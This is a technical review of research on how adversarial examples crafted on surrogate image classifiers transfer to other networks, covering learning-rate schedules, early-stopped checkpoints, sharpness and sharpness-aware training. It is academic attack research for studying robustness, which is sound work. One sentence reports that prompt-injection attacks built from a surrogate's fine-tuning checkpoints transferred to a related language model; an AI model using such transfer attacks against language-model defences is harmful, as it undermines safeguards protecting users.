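*The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak et al., 2020) proposes that the early learning rate shapes the rest of training by limiting curvature. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature λ, a full-batch gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. Curvature tends to grow early in training until it reaches this limit, the break-even point, after which training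 avoids regions of higher curvature. The limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for 0.01. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the highest curvatures measured at these rates were 26 and 211.

These numbers fit the theory well, but they don't show that the early rate alone is responsible, because the main runs kept one rate throughout, as BenShmuel's did. An additional experiment divided every rate by ten after epoch 100, and the runs still ranked in the same order by peak gradient noise. But the peaks come early, so a drop at epoch 100 could hardly have changed them, and the run that started with the higher rate still had the higher rate afterwards. The later rate also has its own effect on curvature. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) confirms at large scale that sharpness increases when the learning rate falls, as expected if a lower rate raises the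 limit. But Gubri and colleagues measured a sudden decrease in sharpness after their learning rate drops, so the direction of the change may depend on the network or the measure.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025), by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, casts doubt on BenShmuel's idea that early alignment brings two networks to the same minimum. They copied a network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the two to different minima, separated by a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between their weights. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Adam made training more sensitive to such changes, while a slower initial rise in the learning rate made it less sensitive, so using Adam at a high learning rate from the first step is unlikely to bring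 two networks together. If nearly identical networks separate this easily, similar first updates are unlikely to bring two networks with unrelated initial weights to the same minimum. The two could still respond to images in similar ways after reaching different minima, which would be enough for BenShmuel's explanation.

Early differences can last. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of small networks from identical weights, then trained one on the handwritten digits 0–4 followed by 5–9, and the other on 5–9 followed by 0–4. Both then trained on all ten digits with identical batches. After 50,000 of these shared updates, their accuracies differed by only 0.18 percentage points on average, but their internal representations differed at least as much as they had after 10,000. Given the sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found, almost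 any early difference might have left such a gap. Mutlu did not include pairs with the same task order and only a trivial difference, so the study does not show how much of the gap came from the order. It also tested whether an early difference survives between networks that began as copies, whereas BenShmuel's explanation requires an early *similarity* to survive between unrelated networks.

The later learning rate may determine how long early effects last. Yu and colleagues compared two learning-rate schedules for training a language model, with the same peak, final value and total, and exchanged one stage at a time between them. Exchanging the early or middle stage barely changed the final loss, while exchanging the late stage closed about 90% of the gap. The schedules shared the same initial warm-up, however, so the exchange left the very first steps untouched. In their mathematical model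 of training with weight vectors of fixed length, the fraction of an early difference that survives a later stage is

H = exp(−b Σ η²)

where b is a constant and the sum runs over the steps of that stage. Because the rate enters as a square, each step at 0.01 erases as much as 10,000 steps at 0.0001. The model describes how well the weights point towards the best solution, and it may not carry over to input gradients. If it does, early alignment would survive best in a high-then-low pair, and the close alignment that BenShmuel saw after constant training at 0.01 would be unlikely to date from the first steps.

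*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) fits this pattern. Networks first trained on degraded images recovered much of their lost accuracy when the learning rate was reset to its initial value at the switch to clean images. Their accuracy stayed lower when training restarted at a low rate of 0.001.

### "Objective" transferability

BenShmuel divides transferability into an early part and a traditional part. He calls the early part "nonobjective" because the person training the networks can strengthen or weaken it. He recommends that researchers isolate the traditional part, which he calls "objective" and says "evolves naturally and independently of the inserted parameters".

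Neither learning rate gives a natural angle, because no network trains without settings. A rate of 0.0001 is as much the trainer's choice as 0.01. The lower rate weakens early alignment, but it also changes every later step, so the angle it produces is not the other pair's angle minus the early effect. There is also no reason to expect the early and later effects to add up.

A more defensible version of the distinction separates results that hold across a stated range of reasonable settings from results that don't. "Reasonable" might mean that clean accuracy comes close to the best the architecture can reach. Suppose that adversarial examples made for one network fool another of the same architecture on 60% of images at a learning rate of 0.01 and on 30% at 0.0001, while they fool a network of a different architecture on 50% and 25%. These percentages change with the learning rate, so they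 are not properties of the architecture, but examples transfer better within an architecture at both learning rates. By this standard, the angle in BenShmuel's long-run experiment is not a stable property, because it differs even between two learning rates that give similar accuracy.

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) uses a similar idea in a procedure for comparing training algorithms. The researcher logs many runs with randomly chosen settings, repeatedly draws subsets of them, and notes which conclusion each subset supports. They accept a conclusion only if at least a fixed share of the repetitions agree on it, and otherwise conclude nothing. In one example, 78.8% of repetitions contradicted the claim that SGD performs better than Adam, which is enough to reject the claim if the required share is 75%, but not if it is 80%.

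The answer still depends on the range of settings the researcher allows. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) observes that researchers often choose this range without justifying it in print. For transferability, the range has to cover the settings of both networks, including pairs whose settings differ. BenShmuel's long-run pairs always shared a learning rate, but an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can't count on that.

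## How much does the surrogate's training length change the result?

An attacker who trains a surrogate can save a checkpoint after every epoch and compute adversarial examples on any of them. Attackers usually use the checkpoint that classifies best, which tends to come near the end of training. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) found that this is often a poor choice, and that adversarial examples from a checkpoint about a third of the way through training could transfer far better.

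### The experiment

Miller and Vosoughi used five image architectures: ResNet18, SENet18, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet and DenseNet121. They trained surrogates of each on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs using SGD with momentum, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. The targets had the same five architectures but came from separate 350-epoch training runs, four of which another research group carried out, so even a target with the surrogate's architecture had different weights. Every surrogate and target finished with a clean accuracy between 92% and 96%. The perturbation limit was 0.05 (about 13/255) for pixel values from 0 to 1.

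In the study, a "fully trained" surrogate is the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation images, which fell between epochs 80 and 89. An "undertrained" surrogate is an earlier checkpoint with a higher validation loss. It has to be earlier because validation loss also rises when a network trains for too long and overfits, which means that it learns details peculiar to its training images. An undertrained surrogate is undertrained only relative to the best checkpoint, and may still be a good classifier.

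Most of the comparisons used MI-FGSM, Dong and colleagues' momentum attack. GoogLeNet's robust accuracy on 10,000 validation images was 26.64% when the adversarial examples were made on a fully trained ResNet18, and 5.62% when they were made on the best intermediate checkpoint of the same ResNet18. Random guessing would score about 10%. Both robust accuracies are calculated over all images, but this can't explain the 21-point difference because the target and the images are the same in both cases.

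The table gives the target's robust accuracy under MI-FGSM, in per cent, first for the undertrained surrogate and then for the fully trained one.

| Target | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 surrogate | ImageNet, ResNet18 surrogate | ImageNet, MobileNetV2 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.23 / 15.63 | 2.06 / 4.43 | 21.07 / 20.93 |
| SENet18 | 2.23 / 16.00 | 2.33 / 5.49 | 20.63 / 21.03 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.74 / 18.76 | 11.62 / 15.59 | 5.29 / 4.55 |
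| GoogLeNet | 5.62 / 26.64 | 18.33 / 24.14 | 33.63 / 34.33 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.24 / 15.87 | 12.55 / 15.10 | 31.50 / 29.59 |

On ImageNet, undertraining the ResNet18 surrogate lowered robust accuracy by only two to six points. The drop was larger with a DenseNet121 surrogate, where GoogLeNet's robust accuracy fell from 30.73% to 18.21%. The effect of training length depends heavily on the dataset and the surrogate's architecture.

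Miller and Vosoughi checked whether their fully trained surrogates were unusually weak by using the CIFAR-10 targets as surrogates against one another. The target ResNet18, trained for 350 epochs, left GoogLeNet with a robust accuracy of 29.06%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 26.64% from their own fully trained ResNet18. Their baseline was therefore typical of the surrogates then in use.

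Two later experiments found the same pattern. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, 2021) attacked five targets from successive checkpoints of a ResNet18. Transfer rose sharply in the early epochs and then declined gradually. In Gubri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the surrogate's transfer success rate fell at the end of training while its clean accuracy was still rising. The 14-point advantage of their earlier checkpoint is an average over three training runs, at a perturbation limit of only 4/255. At the same limit on ImageNet, early stopping raised the success rate only from 17.81% to 19.97%.

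### Surrogate epoch against target epoch

Perhaps an intermediate surrogate does well because it resembles the target at some stage of training. This is worth checking because Gubri and colleagues found that the best weight decay for the surrogate was the one used for the target. If the same held for training length, the best surrogate for a target from epoch 31 would also come from epoch 31, and likewise for epoch 88.

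Miller and Vosoughi tested this with two ResNet18 networks, trained separately by the same procedure. They saved every third checkpoint of each, from epoch 1 to epoch 88, and used each of the first network's 30 checkpoints as a surrogate to attack each of the second's 30, which gave 900 robust accuracies. For almost all target epochs, robust accuracy was lowest when the surrogate came from between epochs 20 and 40. If matching the two networks' training lengths mattered most, it would have been lowest when the surrogate and target epochs were equal.

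The map is less useful for comparing early targets with late ones, because barely trained targets make many errors even without an attack. But for any one target checkpoint, these errors are the same for every surrogate, so the valley reflects a real difference between surrogates.

This result comes from only one pair of networks, with one architecture and one set of training settings. The main CIFAR-10 results add some support, because surrogates from around epoch 30 still worked best against targets trained for 350 epochs on a different schedule. *Query Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller, 2020), an undergraduate thesis that preceded the joint paper, reports that transfer peaked at epoch 32, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, and then declined slowly to epoch 90.

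### Other settings and exceptions

Miller and Vosoughi retrained the ResNet18 surrogate with batch sizes from 32 to 512 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5 to see whether the pattern depended on their settings. An intermediate checkpoint transferred better than the fully trained one in every case, but the best checkpoint came either between epochs 30 and 35 or between epochs 60 and 65, depending on the learning rate. Choosing epoch 32 for a surrogate trained with a different learning rate could therefore miss the peak by 30 epochs.

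The optimiser made more difference. SGD without momentum gave the same pattern, but with Adam the advantage of intermediate checkpoints was smaller. Miller and Vosoughi suggest that optimisers which adapt the step size for each weight don't produce the effect strongly. The smaller advantage may also reflect their definition of full training as the epoch with the lowest validation loss. Adam reached that point at epoch 27 and SGD without momentum at epoch 87, so the Adam surrogate had perhaps not trained for long enough to lose much transferability.

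MobileNetV2 is the clearest exception among the architectures. On ImageNet, the fully trained MobileNetV2 surrogate was slightly better than the undertrained one against three of the five targets, and the differences were small in both directions. Miller and Vosoughi attribute this to its curvature, which does not dip at intermediate epochs as the other surrogates' curvature does. Another possibility is that the surrogate was not trained long enough to reach the stage at which transfer declines. Its final clean accuracy was 66.11%, almost six points below the pretrained target of the same architecture, while the other ImageNet surrogates came close to their counterparts or exceeded them.

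Whether the success rate falls late in the surrogate's training can also depend on the target. Two of Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet targets were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The surrogate's success rate against these two levelled off late in training instead of falling.

Training the networks on adversarial examples can remove the advantage of intermediate checkpoints. Miller and Vosoughi found none when both surrogate and target were robust, meaning that they resisted iterated attacks. However, these networks trained for 45 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, so they differed from the ordinary surrogates in more than robustness.

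In networks trained on single-step adversarial examples without becoming robust, transfer rose slowly to a peak and then collapsed within an epoch or two. Transfer of iterated attacks then gradually recovered, and by the last epoch it was about as high as at its peak. An experimenter who compared only the best and final checkpoints of such a surrogate would conclude that training length hardly mattered.

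### Why this differs from alignment in the first steps

This effect and BenShmuel's are both called "early", but they occur at very different times. BenShmuel measured alignment after a handful of steps, when the networks still classified no better than chance. By epoch 32, a CIFAR-10 surrogate trained with a batch size of 128 has received about 12,500 updates and classifies well. Miller and Vosoughi saved their first checkpoint after a full epoch, so their data don't cover the first few steps.

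Changes in gradient similarity during training also make it unlikely that the peak is left over from early alignment, which should produce high similarity from the start. Miller and Vosoughi computed the cosine similarity between the input gradients of each surrogate checkpoint and each fully trained target. For every pair, it rose sharply after epoch 30, at about the time transfer improved.

In many pairs, gradient similarity then stayed almost constant while transfer declined, so something else must explain the decline. Miller and Vosoughi propose that the explanation is the curvature of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, which is high when input smoothness is low. Curvature had a local minimum at the best intermediate epoch in every architecture except MobileNetV2, and it was higher by the end of training in all five.

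Curvature could matter even when the cosine stays the same, because the cosine was measured on the clean image, where it describes only the first of an iterated attack's 20 steps. If the surrogate's gradient changes quickly from point to point, the later steps may follow details of the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share.

MobileNetV2 fits this explanation. Its transfer hardly declined late in training, and the correlation between gradient similarity and the target's robust accuracy was between −0.95 and −0.99 across its five targets. For the other surrogates, whose transfer declined more clearly, the correlation was between −0.53 and −0.84. A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and the surrogate's architecture accounted for 68% of the variation in robust accuracy. This evidence is correlational, and successive checkpoints of one run are so alike that the very small p-values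 Miller and Vosoughi report probably overstate the amount of independent evidence.

### Using several checkpoints at once

More recent work combines checkpoints instead of looking for the best one. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, averaged the input gradients of many checkpoints from one training run at each step of the attack. To choose them, they measured how much better each checkpoint classified its training images than its validation images, a gap that usually widens as a network overfits. Checkpoint t then received the weight

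pₜ = exp(−k · gapₜ) / Σₛ exp(−k · gapₛ)

where the sum runs over all saved checkpoints. With k = 1 and gaps in percentage points, a checkpoint with a gap of 1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with a gap of 5. They discarded checkpoints whose validation accuracy was below 60% of its final value. From the rest they took those with the largest weights until the weights added up to 98%. The selection uses only the surrogate's own accuracy, so an attacker with no access to the target could make it.

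With a ResNet-18 surrogate and eight ImageNet targets, this selection gave an average transfer success rate of 61.2% at a limit of 16/255, compared with 54.3% for a uniformly random selection. Adding checkpoints to the average in order of weight improved transfer at first, but transfer fell when the last 40 or so, the most overfitted, were included. Averaging over more networks usually helps an attack, so the fall suggests that these checkpoints were harmful.

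Li and colleagues also compared checkpoints with finished networks on CIFAR-10. Using 40 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 gave a success rate of 99.9%, against 98.2% for an attack that averaged over 40 well-trained networks of four architectures. When the surrogate was trained with Adam, the success rate was still 98.3%. This doesn't contradict the weaker effect that Miller and Vosoughi saw with Adam, because rates so close to 100% leave little room for differences. Li and colleagues didn't test checkpoints one at a time, so their gains combine the benefit of less overfitted checkpoints with the benefit of averaging.

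### Two errors in choosing a checkpoint

An experimenter can misjudge the threat to a target in either direction. Suppose that a surrogate has three checkpoints, and that examples made on them fool three targets at these rates:

| Surrogate checkpoint | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 32 | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Epoch 62 | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| Epoch 90 (final) | 60% | 60% | 60% |

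A study that tests only the final checkpoint reports 60%, while one that tests all three and reports the best result for each target averages 78% (80%, 79% and 75%).

An attacker who can't test anything on the real target but has trained copies of the other two can use those copies to choose the surrogate's epoch. When the target is A, epoch 62 does better on B and C, so the attacker uses it and succeeds on 72% of images. In the same way, the attacker chooses epoch 32 against B and succeeds on 70%, and epoch 62 against C and succeeds on 75%. The average is 72.3%, so the first study understates the threat by about 12 points and the second overstates it by about 6.

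Before 2020, according to Miller and Vosoughi, researchers commonly made the mistake of assuming that the most dangerous surrogate was one with the target's own architecture and training procedure, and they judged robustness accordingly. Miller's thesis gives a counterexample in which the iterated attack reduced a MobileNetV2 target's robust accuracy to 6.09% with a fully trained MobileNetV2 surrogate, but to 1.41% with an undertrained ResNet18. (A table in the thesis gives 2.79% for an undertrained ResNet18 against MobileNetV2, still below 6.09%.) Stopping early also saves the attacker computation. Gubri and colleagues' early-stopped CIFAR-10 surrogate needed only 36% of the computation of a full training run, not counting the computation used to find the stopping point.

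Something similar may happen with language models. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports that attacks built with checkpoints from a surrogate's fine-tuning transferred to a related model on which standard attacks failed completely.

Part of the second error is due to chance. If 45 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50% and the experimenter measured each on a separate set of 1,000 images, the best would score about 53.5% by luck. Using the same images for every checkpoint usually reduces this inflation, as does using more images. With Miller and Vosoughi's 10,000 images, the inflation would be about one point, far too little to explain a 21-point gap. The larger risk, shown in the table, is that each target has its own best checkpoint, and an experimenter who picks it uses knowledge of the target that an attacker would lack.

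Miller and Vosoughi's comparison is open to this objection. They chose the fully trained checkpoint by validation loss, but they report the intermediate checkpoint that did best on the targets. They also chose ResNet18 as the strongest surrogate by its average result on those targets. They did find that the best epoch was the same for all targets under every attack but one, so an attacker could have found it by testing on other networks. That would remove the error in the example, since the same row would be best for every target. But their CIFAR-10 targets were all trained with the same code and learning-rate schedule, and the best epoch might have been different for a target trained another way.

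Gubri and colleagues chose their checkpoint without using the final targets. Their 14-point gain on CIFAR-10 is therefore the better guide to what an attacker could gain by stopping early, at least against targets trained much like those used to choose the checkpoint.

Searching for the best surrogate checkpoint, even when done honestly, can mislead a study of what networks have in common. Wang and colleagues showed that the choice of surrogate alone can produce high success rates in untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255, a setting they distrust.

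## Is the cause training length or the learning-rate schedule?

An early checkpoint has trained for fewer epochs than the final one and, if the learning rate drops partway through, has also spent less time at the lower rate. Transfer in Miller's CIFAR-10 runs peaked at epoch 32, shortly after such a drop, so either difference could explain the peak. In 2023, Gubri and colleagues separated the two effects by changing when the rate dropped.

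### Moving the drop

The learning rate for their standard CIFAR-10 surrogate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 50 and 100 of 150. They used the checkpoint from every epoch to attack their ten targets, with 1,000 test images that all ten targets classified correctly. The transfer success rate jumped after each drop in learning rate and then declined. For each target, it was highest between epochs 51 and 55. On ImageNet, where the learning rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, the best epoch for every target except the two vision transformers was 31, 35, 62 or 67.

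They then trained five CIFAR-10 surrogates, each with a single tenfold drop in learning rate at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak in success rate moved with the drop every time. It was about equally high in four surrogates and lower in the one whose learning rate dropped at epoch 25, before the network's rapid initial improvement had ended. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the success rate levelled off and had no peak.

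The table shows where two checkpoints fall under each of these schedules.

| Single drop at epoch | Checkpoint from epoch 55 | Checkpoint from epoch 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 epochs after the drop | 105 epochs after the drop |
| 50 | 5 epochs after the drop | 80 epochs after the drop |
| 75 | Before the drop | 55 epochs after the drop |
| 100 | Before the drop | 30 epochs after the drop |
| 125 | Before the drop | 5 epochs after the drop |
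| None | On the plateau | On the plateau |

An attacker who always stops at epoch 55 does well if the learning rate dropped at epoch 50, but gains nothing if the drop was scheduled for epoch 75. If the rate drops at epoch 125, the best checkpoint comes late, in the last sixth of training. The advice to stop early is therefore incomplete, whereas advice to stop soon after the learning rate drops fits all five schedules.

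Training length still matters, because transfer declines as training continues at the lower rate. But the number of epochs since the rate dropped predicts the decline better than the total does. All of these schedules lower the rate abruptly, so we can't tell from them whether transfer would peak, or when, if the rate fell gradually.

### Do networks learn robust features first?

Before 2023, the usual explanation was that networks first learn robust features, which small changes to an image can't easily disturb, and later learn brittle ones. Benz and others had suggested this in 2021, and it didn't involve the learning-rate schedule.

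The definitions come from work by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. A feature is a function f that assigns a number to each image. In a two-class task with labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ β, with β > 0

where E is the average over images. The feature is γ-robust if enough of this agreement remains after an attacker has changed every image in the worst way the perturbation limit allows:

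E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition for every γ ≥ 0. Suppose the average agreement is 0.6. If an attacker can lower it by 0.2 on every image, the average is still 0.4, so the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 1, the average becomes −0.4, so the feature points to the wrong class.

On this account, a surrogate from early in training relies mostly on robust features. These are more generic, so attacks on the surrogate also work against other networks. (An attack can still disturb a robust feature if its perturbation limit is larger than the one in the definition, or of a different kind.) A fully trained surrogate has also learned brittle features, and attacks on those transfer less well.

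The hypothesis predicts that, as training continues, transfer should fall for a surrogate that can learn only robust features and rise for one that can learn only non-robust features. Gubri and colleagues tested this with two altered versions of CIFAR-10 from Ilyas and colleagues, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on each and attacked the ten ordinary targets. Transfer from both surrogates peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and declined after each peak, as it did for the surrogate trained on ordinary CIFAR-10.

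They also reversed the test by training the surrogate on ordinary images and attacking four ResNet-50 targets, one trained on robust features and three on different non-robust datasets. Under the hypothesis, a surrogate from early in training should be best against the first target, and one from late in training should be best against the other three. Instead, the same epoch was best against all four.

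These results are strong evidence against the hypothesis as an explanation of early stopping. A surrogate with hardly any robust features can't become worse by relying on them less. Training on the non-robust dataset was unstable at a learning rate of 0.1 and had to start at 0.05, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. But halving the rate is unlikely to turn a predicted rise into a decline.

Gubri and colleagues go further and conclude that early networks represent both kinds of feature more like other networks do. This doesn't necessarily follow, because transfer success also depends on input smoothness. A surrogate whose gradient changes slowly could transfer better to all four targets without sharing more features with any of them. Networks may still learn robust features first, even if that isn't why early checkpoints transfer well.

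Whether robustness makes a network a better surrogate is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that training on slightly perturbed adversarial examples improved a surrogate, while strong perturbations made it worse. As the perturbations grew, input smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, but the similarity between the surrogate's gradients and those of ordinary targets kept falling. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, the robustness of 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks did not predict how well they worked as surrogates, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. A rise and then a fall in surrogate quality, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, would also produce a weak correlation.

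Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that attacks transfer better from robust systems to non-robust ones than in the other direction. They suggest that robust systems are sensitive to compact, meaningful regions of an image, which matter to other systems too. But reversing the direction also changes the target, and a non-robust target is easier to fool whatever the source of the attack.

### Sharpness before and after the drop

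Gubri and colleagues instead propose sharpness as the explanation. They measured it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvature over all directions. Both fell abruptly at each drop in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then rose slowly while transfer declined.

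They picture the loss as a valley. At a high learning rate, each step carries the weights across the valley and partway up the other side. After the learning rate drops, the steps are short enough for the weights to reach the valley floor, where attacks made on the surrogate transfer best. With further training, the weights sink into deep, narrow holes in the floor. The loss is lower there, but what the surrogate has learned is too specific to that network for attacks to transfer well.

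Overshooting, where a step goes past the lowest point along its own direction, was estimated every four updates. It was greater in the five epochs before the first learning-rate drop than in the five after it, which supports the first part of this explanation. The difference was smaller at the second drop. The slow rise in sharpness afterwards is also plausible, because a lower learning rate raises the limit on curvature.

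However, sharpness can change without any change in what the network computes. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of a layer's weights, so multiplying them by c only divides the layer's curvature by c². For example, halving the weights makes the layer four times as sharp but leaves the adversarial examples unchanged.

Weight decay could produce part of the measured rise in this way. At a batch size of 128, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates. The weight decay was 0.0005 and the rate after the first drop was 0.01, which a momentum of 0.9 makes about ten times as effective. Over the next 50 epochs, weight decay alone would multiply the weights by

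exp(−391 × 50 × 0.0005 × 0.01 × 10) ≈ 0.38

and the curvature by 1/0.38², or about seven. The real effect must be smaller, because the gradient steps lengthen the weights again. It can't explain the sudden fall at the drop either, since weight decay shortens the weights by only about 2% in an epoch. But it does mean that the slow rise in sharpness is weak evidence about why transfer declines.

### Training a flatter surrogate

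A better test is to train for low sharpness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 to improve clean accuracy, does this by changing the training objective. As *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) explains, SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, in addition to the usual weight decay:

L_SAM(θ) = max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e)

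Finding the exact maximum would be too expensive, so SAM approximates it with one step uphill. It then computes the gradient at that worse point and applies it to the original weights:

eₜ = ρ · ∇L(θₜ) / ‖∇L(θₜ)‖
θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇L(θₜ + eₜ) + λθₜ)

The first line is an adversarial attack on the weights, with ρ as the perturbation limit. Each update needs two gradients, so training takes about twice as much compute.

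An example with one weight shows why SAM avoids narrow minima. Let the loss be ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and suppose the weight is almost exactly at the minimum. Ordinary gradient descent would barely move it. SAM uses the gradient at a distance ρ, which is about hρ, so it moves the weight by about ηhρ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the weight moves by 0.05 if the curvature is 100 and by 0.005 if it is 10. The loss rises to 0.125 in the first case and to 0.000125 in the second, a thousandfold difference, so the weight can stay close to the bottom of a wide minimum but not of a narrow one.

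With the original ρ of 0.05, SAM raised the average transfer success rate on CIFAR-10 from 56.6% to 77.3%. Gubri and colleagues then used separate images and targets to search for the ρ that gave the best transfer, and chose an unusually large neighbourhood (the paper gives ρ as 0.3 in one place and 0.4 in another). The table compares this version with other ways of training a ResNet-50 surrogate. Each figure is the average success rate over ten targets at a perturbation limit of 4/255, on images that all ten classified correctly before the attack.

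| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, final checkpoint | 56.06% | 17.81% |
| SGD, early-stopped | 70.16% | 19.97% |
| SGD, weights averaged over the last quarter of training | 60.26% | 20.83% |
| Training on very slightly perturbed adversarial examples | 62.45% | 49.74% |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 85.50% | 48.75% |

The SAM surrogate transferred best at the end of training, so a long run isn't harmful in itself. The SAM surrogate also wasn't a better classifier than the SGD surrogate, with clean accuracy of 94.6% against 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% against 75.7% on ImageNet.

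The ImageNet results are harder to explain with a single cause. SAM gained 31 points there and early stopping only two. If both work by reducing sharpness, early stopping must have reduced it very little on ImageNet, but Gubri and colleagues measured sharpness only for the CIFAR-10 surrogate trained with SGD. They don't report the sharpness of the SAM surrogates, so their results link transfer to a method designed to reduce sharpness rather than to measured sharpness.

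### What else does SAM change?

SAM could improve transfer for a reason other than lower sharpness. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared it with methods that penalise other quantities, and also measured gradient similarity. The table gives their results for ResNet18 surrogates and a VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, using untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's gradients and those of an ordinarily trained target.

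| Surrogate training | Quantity penalised | Gradient similarity | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.141 | 42.3% |
| Input gradient regularisation | Gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels | 0.139 | 55.6% |
| Input Jacobian regularisation | Gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels | 0.185 | 65.8% |
| Explicit gradient regularisation | Gradient of the loss with respect to the weights | 0.153 | 52.5% |
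| SAM | Highest loss near the current weights | 0.196 | 64.3% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | Both of the quantities above | 0.219 | 70.1% |

SAM raised the cosine by 39%, from 0.141 to 0.196. Demontis and colleagues' approximation implies that a small step along the surrogate's gradient therefore raises the target's loss 39% more than it would without SAM, regardless of the surrogate's sharpness. SAM also improved input smoothness, but less than the two input penalties did.

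Input gradient regularisation left the cosine almost unchanged but raised the success rate by 13 points, so input smoothness seems to help even without better alignment. Smoothness also matters more as the perturbation limit grows. When Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16 with a limit of 4/255, the success rate across all the surrogates they used correlated at 0.92 with gradient similarity and 0.61 with smoothness. At 16/255, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.77.

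SAM's advantage also depends on the data. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Jacobian regularisation transferred better than SAM in all 24 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, SAM did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons with untargeted attacks. If sharpness in weight space were the main cause, a penalty on sensitivity to the pixels shouldn't so consistently beat a method that reduces sharpness directly, as it did on ImageNette.

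The reason SAM aligns gradients is still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a SAM network approximates an average over many possible solutions, so attacking it is like attacking an ensemble. This would connect flatness with alignment, but they offer it as a conjecture. Strong regularisation is not enough by itself, since stronger weight decay did not improve transfer in Gubri and colleagues' experiments.

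### Many networks from one high learning rate

An earlier method, LGV (large geometric vicinity), produced flatter networks that were mostly worse surrogates. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) started from a fully trained ImageNet ResNet-50 and trained it for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half its original starting rate. They saved 40 copies of the weights during this training and used the gradient of a different copy at each step of the attack. The average success rate was 71%, compared with 23% for the original network, on 2,000 images that all eight targets had classified correctly before the attack.

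The saved networks were flatter than the original, with an average largest Hessian eigenvalue of 168, compared with 558. But most of them, when attacked individually, produced adversarial examples that transferred worse than the original's, so low sharpness alone is not enough to improve transfer.

Averaging the 40 sets of weights into a single network worked much better, giving a largest eigenvalue of 30 and an average success rate of 50%. At a high constant learning rate, each saved network lies partway up the side of the valley, and averaging moves the weights back towards the middle. A drop in the learning rate may do something similar, which would explain why transfer peaks after the drop but only levels off at a constant learning rate.

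LGV worked reliably at learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1. Below 0.005 its benefit faded quickly, perhaps because the copies stayed too close to the original network. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 cut the success rate against a ResNet-50 target from 95% to 9% and clean accuracy from 67% to 33%. The loss did not diverge until the rate reached 50, so a training run can look stable and still produce surrogates that transfer poorly. The best rate was 0.1 for two Inception targets and 0.05 for the ResNet targets.

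LGV's benefit also depends on the starting network. Zhang and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 surrogate they had already trained with SAM. Collecting the copies with SGD lowered the success rate against a ResNet-50 target from 76.8% to 70.8%, while collecting them with SAM raised it to 81.5%. They infer that exploring widely matters less than staying in a region of good surrogates.

### Flatness around the adversarial example

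Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 looks for flatness in the pixels instead of the weights. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) compares making an adversarial example to training and trying it on other networks to testing. In this analogy, an example at a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss is overfitted to the surrogate. If the target's loss has a similar shape but is shifted slightly, the example will miss a narrow peak but may still land on a broad one.

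*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a theoretical basis. It proves an upper bound on the attacker's risk over the possible targets, where lower risk means the attack succeeds more often. The bound grows with three quantities: the risk on the surrogates, the sharpness of the loss around the adversarial example, and the difference between the surrogates and the targets. Reducing the sharpness lowers the bound as long as the other two don't increase. This sharpness is measured around the example rather than in the surrogate's weights, so the bound doesn't imply that a surrogate with flatter weights will transfer better.

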